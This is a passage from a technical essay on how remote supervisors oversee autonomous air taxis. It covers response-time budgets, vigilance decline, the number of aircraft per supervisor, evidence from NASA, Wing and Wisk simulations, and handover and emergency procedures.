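The 13-second margin could also be smaller in practice. Williams's 21-second response time for an unexpected alert with sound, which includes the usual call to controllers, would leave about 2.5 seconds. With his 40-second response time for a silent alert, the turn would start far too late. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, since his pilots generally had more warning than this encounter allows. Turning at 7 degrees a second would save about seven seconds, but the air taxi would have to bank at about 38 degrees with passengers on board. Climbing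 would not be quicker, because gaining 450 feet would take 54 seconds at the 500 feet a minute that NASA's simulated drone could manage.

Better design can save pilots a few seconds. In a NASA simulation that Fern reports, pilots took 2.2 to 3.3 seconds to enter a manoeuvre when the software had already loaded its suggestion into the controls, and 7.7 to 8.8 seconds when it had not. Eight of the nine remote pilots surveyed by Stroeve and colleagues preferred a proposed route to a display of headings to avoid. But a pilot in a hurry may accept a bad suggestion. Rorie and colleagues also note that single recommendations were too difficult to certify, so NASA moved to displays that show a range of safe headings.

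Pilots also need to know when to manoeuvre without waiting for controllers' approval. The same early simulation had no separate warning before a loss of well clear. When an encounter began with less than 15 seconds left, pilots still waited for approval 47% of the time. In a later simulation with a "maneuver now" warning, they waited 20% of the time. The displays differed in other ways too, so the warning may not explain the whole drop, but 20% is still too high. An air-taxi company should agree with controllers beforehand which manoeuvres need no approval.

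The aircraft could also calculate how long it can safely wait for its remote pilot. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) proposes a "wait time map" that estimates this for each situation. If a command arrives in time, the software chooses a manoeuvre that follows the pilot's intention as closely as it can. In 10,000 computer-simulated encounters, waiting caused no near mid-air collisions or severe losses of separation. The design is sensible because it gives the pilot as much time as is safe and doesn't depend on a reply. It still has to be tested with real people, who may send a late command that contradicts a turn the aircraft has already started.

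### Watching a machine that usually works

All these figures apply only if someone is paying attention when the alert arrives. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, later experiments found that it can begin within five minutes if the task is demanding.

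Researchers disagree about why operators' vigilance declines. According to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019), some blame the dull displays used in laboratories, which leave people bored and with no sense of control. Others think automation contributes to the decline however good the display is, because it turns an active job into a monitoring job. If the second group is right, a better control station will only partly prevent the decline.

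Over-trust adds to the problem. A supervisor who has seen the automation make a thousand correct diversions expects the next one to be correct too, and checks it less carefully. Researchers call this complacency, although it's a fairly rational way to use limited attention. It does the most harm when the automation is very reliable, because the supervisor gets almost no practice at catching its mistakes.

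The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators are left with the rare, hard cases, which they have had little chance to practise. A supervisor of air taxis would have to judge whether a strange diversion is a fault or a sensible response to something off-screen, and might have to do this only once a year.

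For *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised four simulated drones in a laboratory for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half the time. Some checked their phones, read books or got up for snacks, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. The drones needed human input 5% of the time, but most participants interacted with the simulation 11% of the time, apparently because they wanted more to do.

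Some operators performed well despite being distracted for much of the session. The top performer concentrated for most of it, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower while distracted for almost a third of it. He switched his attention back to the drones often enough to keep performing well. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Reactions to the system's prompts generally got faster over the four hours, even as people found it harder to concentrate.

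This is less reassuring for air taxis, because participants earned points over four hours by finding and destroying targets and could make up for a minute's inattention later, which a remote operator who misses a collision warning can't do. *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, by Boyer, Cummings and colleagues, reports a related experiment in which people who were least engaged after a long dull period did worse when a demanding missile-defence task arrived.

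In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers checked a simulated autopilot's actions for about 90 minutes. The autopilot made a change that needed checking every 8 to 92 seconds. The longer the volunteers had waited for a change, the more slowly they reacted, and they did not respond to about 10% of the changes. Their eye movements predicted their reaction times better than chance, so a control station might one day use eye tracking to detect when a supervisor's attention has drifted. The study was small, and its longest wait was about a minute and a half, while a supervisor may wait for days between real emergencies.

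### Wisk's answer

Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy, told Aviation Week that supervisors will "not be doing much at all" during normal flights. If a critical system fails, the aircraft will start an automatic landing without waiting for anyone. Lovegren argued that people are bad at going from a relaxed state to intense activity, and that expecting them to step in during an emergency adds risk.

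He and the psychologists agree on this point, and the time budget supports his view for anything that happens in seconds. His other argument, that human error features in most accidents, is weaker because accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. His description is also hard to reconcile with the supervisor's role in Boeing and Wisk's concept, which includes answering controllers, choosing between holding and diverting, and overriding the aircraft if needed. If Wisk doesn't depend on the supervisor's response time, it can't count a quick override as a safeguard.

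It is less clear how bored these supervisors would be. Suppose each of three air taxis makes two flights an hour, and the supervisor must accept a plan, authorise take-off, check in with controllers and commit to landing for each flight. The supervisor would then have 24 tasks an hour, or one every two and a half minutes, much more than in the drone experiment. But Wisk wants to reduce or remove manual steps such as calling controllers for each take-off, which would make the job more like the one in the experiment.

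### Which remedies help

One remedy is to give supervisors more to do. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) tested alerts meant to draw people back to the task during four-hour sessions. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who could concentrate without them. Artificial prompts may also teach supervisors to dismiss alerts. Useful work is a better choice, such as checking the camera image of each landing pad a few minutes before arrival. This keeps the supervisor involved and may reveal a problem while there is still time to divert.

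Shorter shifts and regular breaks are also worthwhile. Mackworth's half-hour is a reasonable starting limit for watching without a change of task, though an air-taxi supervisor may last longer if the work is varied. The drawback of frequent breaks is that someone else has to take over aircraft in flight. Rest also can't make up for too little warning time. Even a rested supervisor needs about ten seconds to respond to a warning, and traffic detected at 1 mile leaves less time than that.

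In such cases, the only real remedy is to automate the decision. The automation then has to be good enough to work without human intervention, and it can fail in odd ways. Stroeve and colleagues describe computer simulations in which a modelled pilot followed the avoidance display too literally. The aircraft turned away from traffic, turned back towards its course, met the same conflict and turned away again, and never reached its destination. Software following the same rule could do the same. A supervisor could not improve the first turn but would have several minutes to notice the pattern and send the aircraft another way.

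### Sorting decisions by time

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and operations, proposes that in large teams of drones, humans set the mission's goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft handle anything urgent. To apply this to an air taxi, a designer needs to know which decisions are urgent. The designer can use the time budget to compare the time available for a response with the time supervisors take in realistic tests, including tests with unexpected events. Both times should cover the same steps, including the link delay and any call to controllers.

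| Supervisor's role | When to use it | Example | If the supervisor doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the decision | Even slow responders have time, and the aircraft can wait safely | Authorising take-off | The aircraft waits |
| Veto the decision | Typical responders have time but slow ones may not, or waiting is unsafe | Diverting because of low battery | The aircraft goes ahead |
| Review the decision | Typical responders don't have time | Avoiding traffic first detected at 1 mile | The aircraft has already acted |

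"Slow" should be defined with a number. For most decisions, a reasonable choice would be the time within which 95% of responses arrive, with a stricter measure where a late response could kill someone. An alert that a supervisor never notices should stay in the data as a very slow response.

A veto is useful only if the supervisor sees the aircraft's plan early enough and has a better alternative. An aircraft that diverts because its battery is low must still land soon if the diversion is cancelled, so the control station should show the other landing sites within reach. During a last-second swerve, a veto could be dangerous, because the command might arrive halfway through the turn and steer the aircraft back towards the traffic. NASA's researchers list as an open question whether to lock remote pilots out of automatic collision avoidance. The time budget favours a lockout for the last few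 seconds, provided the control station shows that it is active. Afterwards, the supervisor can tell air traffic controllers what happened and check that the way back to the route is clear.

Who should make a decision can change during a flight. An air taxi waiting for a blocked pad to clear may have enough charge to hold for ten minutes, which is ample time for the supervisor to choose another vertiport. With three minutes of holding time left, the aircraft should pick a site itself and let the supervisor object. Once it has only enough charge to reach that site, it should go there, and the supervisor should warn the people on the ground.

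## Setting the number of aircraft per supervisor

A time budget assumes that the supervisor is free when the alert arrives, and each extra aircraft makes this less likely. Ten minutes of holding time is ample for choosing another vertiport, unless two other aircraft need a decision in the same ten minutes. Setting the number of aircraft per supervisor is therefore a safety decision, although companies mostly discuss it as a matter of cost.

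### The fan-out formula

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. They used two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it ready to be left alone again. They called the resulting number fan-out:

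fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly for 270 seconds alone and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the supervisor has time to deal with nine others, so the fan-out is ten.

This supervisor never rests, because ten aircraft needing 30 seconds each fill the whole 300-second cycle. The schedule works only if each aircraft needs attention just as the supervisor finishes with the one before, but real requests bunch together. If they arrive at random and vary in length, with the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about a minute with ten aircraft and six or seven seconds with three. A minute's wait does no harm when an aircraft needs its next flight plan accepted, but it is far too long for a collision warning.

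Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, and her colleagues corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. An aircraft waits while the operator is busy with another one, has not yet noticed that it needs help, or is working out what it was doing. If these delays add 30 seconds to each interaction in the example, the fan-out drops from ten to 5.5, or five whole aircraft.

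Cummings and Mitchell reported in 2008 that accounting for waiting time cut the number of drones an operator was predicted to control in a simulation by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated version, where operators mainly dealt with exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. An air-taxi supervisor would work in much the same way, so better automation is unlikely to eliminate the problem.

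The formula is also of little use for emergencies. In the earlier estimate of an air-taxi supervisor's routine work, each aircraft needed attention eight times an hour. If each task takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 15, five times Wisk's target of three. But if an emergency on one aircraft occupied the supervisor for ten minutes, a supervisor with three aircraft would have about three routine tasks fall due on the other two. With 15 aircraft, about 19 would fall due on the other 14, and some of those aircraft would be waiting for permission to land.

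### When two aircraft need attention at once

A designer can estimate how often demands will overlap. If each of *n* aircraft independently needs attention for a fraction *p* of the time, the chance that two or more need it at a given moment is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The table uses a *p* of 5%.

| Aircraft | Share of time when two or more need attention | Minutes in an eight-hour shift |
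|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 11 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 41 |
| 20 | 26% | 127 |

Going from three aircraft to ten makes overlaps about 12 times as common, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of aircraft.

The calculation underestimates how often aircraft need attention at the same time, because aircraft over one city share their weather, landing sites and radio networks. Suppose a storm or a closed vertiport affects every aircraft 1% of the time, and each aircraft still needs attention 5% of the time in total. With three aircraft, at least two need attention at once 1.5% of the time, twice as often as if their faults were independent. All three need attention together about 1% of the time, which is 80 times as often. A ratio based on independent faults would therefore leave the supervisor without enough help during a storm or closure.

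Sharing aircraft among a team reduces overlaps. If four supervisors each watch their own three aircraft, at least one of them faces an overlap 2.9% of the time. If they share all 12, more than four aircraft need attention at once only about 0.02% of the time. Both arrangements have a ratio of 1:3. The 0.02% figure holds only if a free colleague can take over an aircraft instantly, which is unrealistic, and sharing helps much less when a storm affects all 12.

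### Collision warnings hold up while other work slips

NASA's 2018 detect-and-avoid simulation tested the effects of giving one pilot more aircraft. Rorie and colleagues analysed the results of 15 pilots, who each controlled one, three and five simulated drones the size of a military Reaper, for 40 minutes at a time. The pilots sent the drones to circle over places of interest, watched a camera feed, answered messages and avoided traffic. They had no automation designed to help them control several aircraft at once.

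| Measure | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to a single conflict on the selected drone | 12.3 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Average response to a warning, all conflicts | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Conflicts in which the pilot lost well clear | 0% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Average time to answer a text message | 44 s | 69 s | 81 s |
| Circling tasks completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
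| Average time spent circling after a task should have ended | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |
| Total workload rating | 32 | 66 | 76 |

Pilots kept their aircraft away from other traffic fairly well. They lost well clear once with three drones and twice with five, out of roughly 90 conflicts in each condition, which is too few losses to establish a trend. In two of the three cases, the pilot avoided the traffic but turned back to the route too soon. In the third, with five drones, the pilot responded too slowly.

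Performance declined much more on tasks without an alarm. With five drones, pilots left an aircraft circling for over two minutes too long in 45% of tasks, compared with 15% with three drones. One pilot called five "definitely the workload max" and recommended two-hour shifts because the work was exhausting.

Pilots seem to have kept up with the urgent task by neglecting the others. This was sensible in the simulation, but an air-taxi supervisor's less urgent tasks include answering air traffic controllers and noticing that a landing slot has changed. A company that measures only how quickly supervisors respond to alarms could conclude that five aircraft are as easy to supervise as one.

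### A test with 76 delivery drones

At the delivery company Wing, one pilot can be responsible for far more aircraft. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested Wing pilots at one of the company's training facilities, using Wing's software and a simulated fleet over the Dallas–Fort Worth area. They excluded one of the seven pilots because the simulator had the wrong settings.

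Each pilot completed two one-hour trials. The first averaged about 27 or 31 drones in the air, depending on the number of launch sites, and the second averaged 76. In both trials, crewed aircraft approached the delivery area and the weather later turned bad. Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. Software used the readings to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 as the threshold for overload.

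Average workload was 28.5 with 27 drones, 29.4 with 31 and 29.2 with 76. Pilots answered 93% of questions about the situation correctly in the first trial and 96% in the second. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make pilots perform worse.

That conclusion is too broad. Wing's drones receive their orders, fly and deliver without help. The pilot has essentially two commands, which are to pause further departures or to make drones land immediately, and the test excluded the landing command. A pause applies to the whole system, so it takes the same effort with 76 drones as with 27. The pilots also had no contact with staff at the launch sites, and they all did the busier trial second, when they were familiar with the routine. With only six pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in workload.

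Most of the pilots were slow to respond to the weather change at first, a problem that the workload scores did not show. The pilots were supposed to pause departures when a new weather report appeared on the screen. According to the researchers' scoring, four of the six had not done so about two minutes after the update in their first trial, and three still had not after more than five minutes. Most reacted in time in the second trial, probably because they had learned to expect the change.

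The researchers could not manipulate Wing's live weather tools, so they showed the weather report as a few lines of text on a slide. Pilots might do better at work with their usual tools, but in the study, people with a comfortable workload missed the event that mattered most to the fleet.

### The evidence on three, four and ten aircraft

Researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology presented more cautious findings at an aerospace conference in January 2026. According to Aerospace America, they flew five small drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring one. They then ran simulations in which one person monitored several aircraft, and showed operators static mock-ups of a screen showing ten aircraft.

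The operators worried that ten aircraft would put too much information on the screen and seriously weaken their attention. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. Operators also said they could deal with only one problem at a time, so they would need more automation for routine work to monitor several vehicles at once.

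People soon treated these findings as a limit of four aircraft, although the passages quoted from the paper compare four with ten. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, told the magazine that the researchers had firmly indicated that "more than four aircraft would be problematic". In July, Paul Brinkmann wrote in the same magazine that NASA had found that monitoring more than four could overwhelm one person. The passages from the paper do not show where between four and ten the job becomes unsafe, or that four is safe. The opinions about ten also came from people looking at still images, which can show that a display is cluttered but not how well someone would handle ten moving aircraft.

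Wisk (2026) announced on 15 July that it and NASA had run a four-day simulation to test the ratio Wisk wants. They connected Wisk's laboratory to an air traffic control simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Wisk's supervisors watched aircraft flying between two Bay Area airports and spoke to controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. Some scenarios included missed approaches and diversions, and a supervisor could face more than one emergency at a time.

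This setting was much closer to an air taxi's daily work than the Wing study was, especially because the supervisors had to talk to controllers. Wisk said the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of a 1:3 ratio, but outsiders cannot judge that result. Wisk recorded response times, delays, situation awareness and workload, but the announcement gives no figures for any of them. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights the simulation included at a time or per day.

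NASA made a more modest claim in a research overview quoted by AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, writing that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely" in the future. The announcement is reasonable evidence that 1:3 deserves further testing. Evidence for the ratio itself would have to include at least the number of supervisors and emergencies, the slowest responses and a list of what people missed. According to AIN, Wisk has not said when it might try the ratio with real aircraft.

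### What sets the limit

Adams and colleagues believe that the number of aircraft is the wrong thing to regulate when the aircraft are highly automated. In a later presentation summarised by Aptima, Adams said that the need to communicate, rather than the number of drones, drove changes in performance and workload. The older view, which Rorie and colleagues summarise, is that more aircraft usually mean more workload and poorer awareness. But their summary also says that the manageable number depends largely on automation and on how demanding the task is, so the two views partly agree.

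The overlap formula shows how both could be right. If each delivery drone needs individual attention 0.1% of the time, two or more of 76 drones need it at once only 0.3% of the time. With three air taxis that each need attention 5% of the time, this happens more than twice as often. An additional aircraft adds much more to the supervisor's workload when it has its own controller, landing slot and passengers to deal with than when it needs almost no individual attention.

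Wing's and Langley's results can both be correct because they concern different tasks. Wing's pilots monitored the airspace around a fleet and could make one decision for all of it. Langley's operators were thinking about following individual aircraft and dealing with their emergencies. Michael Politowicz, one of the Langley researchers, told Aerospace America that the answer depends on "What are you asking the operator to do?"

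Communication also makes supervising air taxis different from supervising Wing's drones. The Wing pilots had a message window but no duty to reply, so the study left out communication demands, which Adams herself considers the most important factor. An air-taxi supervisor has to answer air traffic controllers and can hold only one conversation at a time, although they can watch several aircraft on one map.

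The number of aircraft per supervisor should also depend on airspace and passengers. An air taxi shares controlled airspace with other passenger aircraft. Its emergencies last longer than a delivery drone's because it cannot simply come down early, and the people on board may need help throughout.

One person can also direct many machines in a military swarm. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports on a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which each commander directed a mixed group of ground and flying robots. The commanders completed their missions, but their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. They could give orders to groups of robots, and losing one robot would not end the mission. Neither condition holds for three air taxis with separate destinations and passengers.

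### What regulators have allowed

Regulators have accepted more than one delivery drone per pilot, but only in particular operations. The general US rule for small commercial drones, section 107.35, forbids one person from operating several at once without a waiver. A group of universities that does drone research for the FAA examined the human limits that would matter if the agency relaxed the rule (ASSURE, 2021). By November 2024, the FAA had certified five US companies to make deliveries beyond the pilot's sight in limited areas, with a team of pilots managing several drones.

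These approvals do not establish a generally safe ratio of aircraft to supervisors, because each depends on the company's drones, software, procedures and delivery area. A change in any of these could alter how much work one drone creates. The approvals are also for flights with nobody on board.

Some other published numbers describe a pilot's workload or a simulator setting, not an approved limit. A pilot at the delivery company Flytrex watches up to ten drones at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. The FAA's limit could be higher. He once brought a drone back safely when the wind rose seconds after take-off, so his job includes rescuing individual aircraft as well as watching the fleet. The ratios of 35, 45 and 200 in the Wing study were simulator settings that controlled how many drones were in the air.

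There is still no agreed method for justifying a ratio. In February 2026, a NASA-sponsored working group was recruiting people to work on workload models, safety metrics and ways to validate operations with several aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026). For now, a company has to persuade the regulator with its own argument.

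### Choosing a ratio

The company should first list each of the supervisor's tasks, how often it occurs, and how long slow supervisors take to do it. It should separate tasks that become more frequent as aircraft are added, such as accepting a flight plan, from tasks that cover the whole fleet, such as checking the weather. Calls to controllers need their own entry because a supervisor cannot make two at once.

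The list gives a first estimate of how busy the supervisor will be. A common rule of thumb in human-factors research is that performance suffers when people are occupied more than about 70% of the time. Ten aircraft in the fan-out example would occupy a supervisor about 83% of the time, even after allowing for bunched requests. Three air taxis that each need 30 seconds of attention eight times an hour would occupy the supervisor only 20% of the time, which leaves room for longer calls and minor problems.

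Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* describes a similar approach, in which the company models sequences of tasks to predict workload before testing people. Such models help designers reject bad designs with little effort, but their predictions can be far off. In the Wing study, Adams and colleagues modelled the pilots' workload as *w* = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*), where *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone and *n* is the number of drones, so each additional drone adds less workload than the one before. With extra work added for the test's events and questions, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the quieter trials and 92 for the busier one, both well into overload. The sensors measured about 29 for each. A model that overestimates workload by a factor of three here could just as easily underestimate it for another job, which would be dangerous.

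Next, the company should work through the worst event that could plausibly affect all of a supervisor's aircraft. Suppose a vertiport closes while every aircraft is heading for it, and each must divert within five minutes. Choosing another site, checking it and agreeing the change with controllers takes 90 seconds per aircraft. One supervisor can divert three aircraft in four and a half minutes, but a fourth would be a minute late. A slower supervisor who needs two minutes per aircraft can divert only two in time.

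The company could limit each supervisor to two aircraft, let the aircraft divert on their own subject to a veto, or create a single command that sends each aircraft to a site reserved for it before departure. With that command, the response to the closure would be one decision for the whole fleet, like Wing's pause. But the company could then justify a higher ratio only if the landing sites had room for all the aircraft and controllers had agreed to the plan in advance.

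The company should then test the ratio with people, against limits it set before seeing the results. It should start with fewer aircraft than the calculation allows and add one at a time. The tests should include unexpected events and two problems at once, since NASA's pilots took about 30 seconds to respond when the aircraft was not the one they had selected. The company should also score routine tasks, to see whether people cope with emergencies by neglecting everything else. Half the participants should start with the larger number of aircraft, so that practice does not make the larger number seem easier to handle than it is.

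The maximum should be the lowest number that any of these steps supports. If the workload estimate allows eight aircraft, the closed-vertiport scenario allows three and the slowest qualified supervisor can handle only two, the maximum is two aircraft per supervisor. Averaging the three results would give about four, which is too many in the situations the procedure is meant to find. The company can train that supervisor further or improve the control station, then repeat the test.

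### Lowering the ratio during operations

The approved number of aircraft per supervisor is a maximum for the conditions in which the company tested it. Conditions can worsen within minutes, so the operations centre needs rules for giving each supervisor fewer aircraft. The centre should write these rules in advance, because an overloaded supervisor may notice the problem later than others do.

| Change in conditions | Response |
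|---|---|
| Storms forecast on several routes | Lower the limit before the next departures |
| A vertiport closes | Stop flights to it and bring in a spare supervisor |
| One aircraft has an emergency | Let the supervisor concentrate on it while a colleague takes the others, or pass it to a specialist |
| Several control links become unreliable | Stop departures across the affected area |
| Controllers are calling more often than in the tests | Delay departures until the calls decrease |
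| A supervisor answers late or asks for relief | Reduce that person's aircraft at once |

Stopping departures reduces a supervisor's workload slowly because the aircraft already in the air still have to land. If a supervisor has three aircraft on 20-minute flights with random departure times, the first lands about five minutes after the stop, on average, and the last after about 15. A forecast is therefore more useful than an alarm for lowering the ratio. For sudden problems, such as a storm reaching the city, the company needs spare supervisors who are already following the operation, because those watching a full set of aircraft can't take over any more.

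Supervisors should be able to refuse another aircraft without justifying the refusal during the shift. Otherwise, someone worried about delaying passengers may accept a third aircraft when two are already demanding. The shift manager can ask the reason afterwards and look for patterns, such as a route that regularly produces too many calls.

Raising the ratio again should take longer than lowering it. When a closed vertiport reopens, several delayed flights may be ready to leave at once, while the supervisors are still catching up on messages and checking new landing slots. The shift manager should release those flights gradually and return to the full ratio only after each supervisor has confirmed the position, destination and remaining charge of every aircraft they are watching.

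## Handovers, emergencies and training in the remote crew

A colleague can relieve an overloaded supervisor by taking over one of their aircraft. The handover takes both people's time, often when they have little to spare. The number of handovers a company needs depends mostly on how it divides flights among its crew.

### Dividing the work

The simplest arrangement is for one supervisor to stay with a flight from take-off to landing, as an airline crew does. No one has to brief a replacement, and the person who sees a fault develop also deals with it. Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* describes two drawbacks for large cargo drones. The company has to find flights that begin and end within one shift, and a pilot whose aircraft are far apart has to follow the weather, routes and traffic in several places.

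A NASA study assumed that different remote pilots would look after aircraft on the ground, near airports and en route. Each pilot would get to know a few places well, but pilots would have to hand over every flight while it was in the air.

That trade-off is a poor one for air taxis, because a 20-minute trip fits into any shift. If three aircraft each make two flights an hour and every flight is handed over twice, the crew has to complete 12 handovers an hour. Each handover occupies two people for one minute, so together they take 24 minutes of staff time. That is twice as long as the 24 routine tasks the same flights need, which take half a minute each.

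Dividing the crew by region is easier to justify. Boeing suggests that each supervisor could work with a single air traffic control sector and hand aircraft over at its boundary, which would stop two controllers from calling the same supervisor at once. But a storm over one sector would then affect all of one supervisor's aircraft while colleagues elsewhere had little to do.

A company can also keep a reserve supervisor free for aircraft in trouble. The experts in the NASA study gave this idea little support because it uses staff inefficiently, but for aircraft with passengers the extra cost seems worth paying. A more serious problem is that someone who waits for weeks between emergencies will be out of practice. The reserve could check the landing-pad cameras for the whole fleet, since they can drop that work at once.

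Sometimes a colleague can take over a task, such as telephoning a vertiport, without taking over the aircraft. NASA's Langley Research Center divides its work this way when it flies small drones beyond the pilot's sight. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, reports that the remote pilot of one drone has a test manager, a safety officer, a radar operator and an airspace monitor in the same operations centre. A research flight needs more staff than a commercial one, but a supervision ratio that counts only pilots would leave out four of these five people.

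For air taxis, the best starting point is probably one supervisor per flight and a reserve on every shift. Handovers would then happen mainly at shift changes and when something goes wrong.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose a supervisor called Ana wants to pass an air taxi to her colleague Ben, and first offers it to him through the control station. Wolter and Davikoff's experts proposed software that tracks everyone's workload and lists the best candidates, based partly on where each person is already working. They also wanted the receiving pilot to be able to review the flight before accepting it. Ben needs that option because the software may not detect that he has just started a difficult call.

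Ana then briefs him. The control station can fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, height, speed, past and expected clearances, faults and nearby traffic. The pilots in the study warned that a person should still verify every item. For an air taxi, the list should also include the remaining charge, the landing sites within reach and anything unusual about the passengers. Ana adds details that the sensors have not recorded, such as a controller's remark that the aircraft may have to hold. The experts suggested that pilots keep running notes during a flight to capture such details.

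Ben accepts by repeating the essentials: "Aircraft 3, going to Harbour, landing decision in six minutes." If he has misunderstood something, Ana can correct him while she still has control.

Next, the system transfers the control link. It checks that Ben's station has permission to command this aircraft and that its settings match those of Ana's station. The second check is there because of the mismatched levers at Nogales. The aircraft should start accepting Ben's commands and stop accepting Ana's in a single step, so that it never has two commanders or none. If the transfer fails, Ana keeps control of the aircraft.

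Finally, Ben checks that the data on his screen is current and that the aircraft has acknowledged a harmless test message, then confirms that he has control by saying "I have Aircraft 3." Ana's screen now shows the aircraft as his. If she stops watching before this point, a failed transfer could leave the aircraft unsupervised while each of them believes the other has it.

The experts could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one operator to the next. The most sensible moment is when the incoming operator confirms the handover, because operators cannot fairly be held responsible for an aircraft before they can command it. The control station should record the time of that confirmation.

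The controllers in the study recommended making planned handovers during a quiet stretch near a sector boundary, before the aircraft's first radio contact with the next sector. Some participants also wanted the new pilot to watch the flight for a while before taking over, and the previous pilot to watch for a while afterwards. Others objected that this would occupy two people and so limit the number of aircraft per pilot. Seating pilots who cover the same region together in "pods" was more popular, since a colleague at the next desk already knows the local weather and traffic.

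### Which aircraft to pass on

When one of a supervisor's aircraft develops a fault, the supervisor can keep it and hand over the healthy ones, or hand over the faulty one. NASA researchers have reached different conclusions about which to do.

In Wolter and Davikoff's online study in May 2022, three commercial pilots, three remote pilots and a dispatcher spent four days talking through scenarios. Six air traffic controllers spent three days doing the same, and both groups met for a final day. The 25 scenarios covered every phase of flight, with ratios such as 1:2, 1:5 and 2:5. Only two were designed around handovers, but the subject came up in nearly all 25.

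The pilots mostly preferred to keep the faulty aircraft, because explaining its condition to someone else would take too long. They made an exception for busy airspace. If a healthy aircraft is approaching a major airport while the faulty one is cruising in quiet airspace, it may be safer to keep the healthy one, since its next instruction could arrive during the handover briefing.

In Langley's plan for flying several small drones, the operator hands over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it, according to Aptima's summary of a 2025 presentation. The plan assumes that the necessary tasks can be done quickly and takes into account whether they need sustained attention.

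Both approaches are meant to give the faulty aircraft one person's full attention, but they need different kinds of spare capacity. If Ana has three aircraft and keeps the faulty one, her colleagues must have room for the other two between them. If she passes it on, she needs one colleague with nothing else to do. Ten supervisors who each watch two aircraft and are allowed to watch three have room for ten more, but none is free to concentrate on a single aircraft.

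Briefing time matters too. Suppose a healthy aircraft takes 40 seconds to explain and a faulty one takes two minutes. Ana can hand over two healthy aircraft in 80 seconds, and she can break off between them to deal with the fault. If she hands over the faulty aircraft instead, the person who understands it best is busy talking for two minutes.

Keeping the troubled aircraft is therefore the better default for air taxis, especially when that aircraft needs a decision within a couple of minutes. Handing it over makes sense if the problem will last and a trained reserve is free, or if the problem is beyond Ana's ability. Boeing's concept also has the supervisor hand over the other aircraft when one needs full attention.

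The evidence for either rule is thin. Nobody in the 2022 study actually handed over an aircraft, so it produced expert opinions but no handover times or error rates. The remote pilots' experience was also narrow, with 5,800 of their combined 6,085 flying hours on one type of large military drone. The NASA-sponsored working group on flights with several aircraft now has a subgroup collecting best practices for roles and handovers in remote crews, according to Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*

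### Two emergencies at once

Suppose Ana is supervising three air taxis, and Ben is the reserve. A warning shows that Aircraft 1's battery is losing charge too fast for it to reach its destination. The only vertiport it can reach is North, five minutes away. Half a minute after the warning, a passenger on Aircraft 2 presses the help button because the man beside her has chest pain. Aircraft 2 could reach North in four minutes, but it is already heading for Harbour, which is eight minutes away and next to a hospital. Aircraft 3 has no problems and will land in 12 minutes.

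The timeline follows the roles in Boeing's concept, which makes hospitality staff responsible for passengers' health. The timings are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Aircraft 1 warns of low charge and begins diverting to North | Aircraft |
| 0:10 | Checks that North's pad is clear and lets the diversion continue | Ana |
| 0:20 | Declares an emergency for Aircraft 1 and tells controllers where it is going | Ana |
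| 0:30 | Answers the help button on Aircraft 2 and asks about the man's condition | Hospitality manager |
| 0:45 | Holds North's pad for Aircraft 1 and sends for a fire crew | Fleet manager and North's vertiport manager |
| 1:00 | Calls an ambulance service and sends the supervisors a one-line report | Hospitality manager |
| 1:15 | Hands over Aircraft 2 | Ana and Ben |
| 2:00 | Asks controllers to give Aircraft 2 priority into Harbour | Ben |
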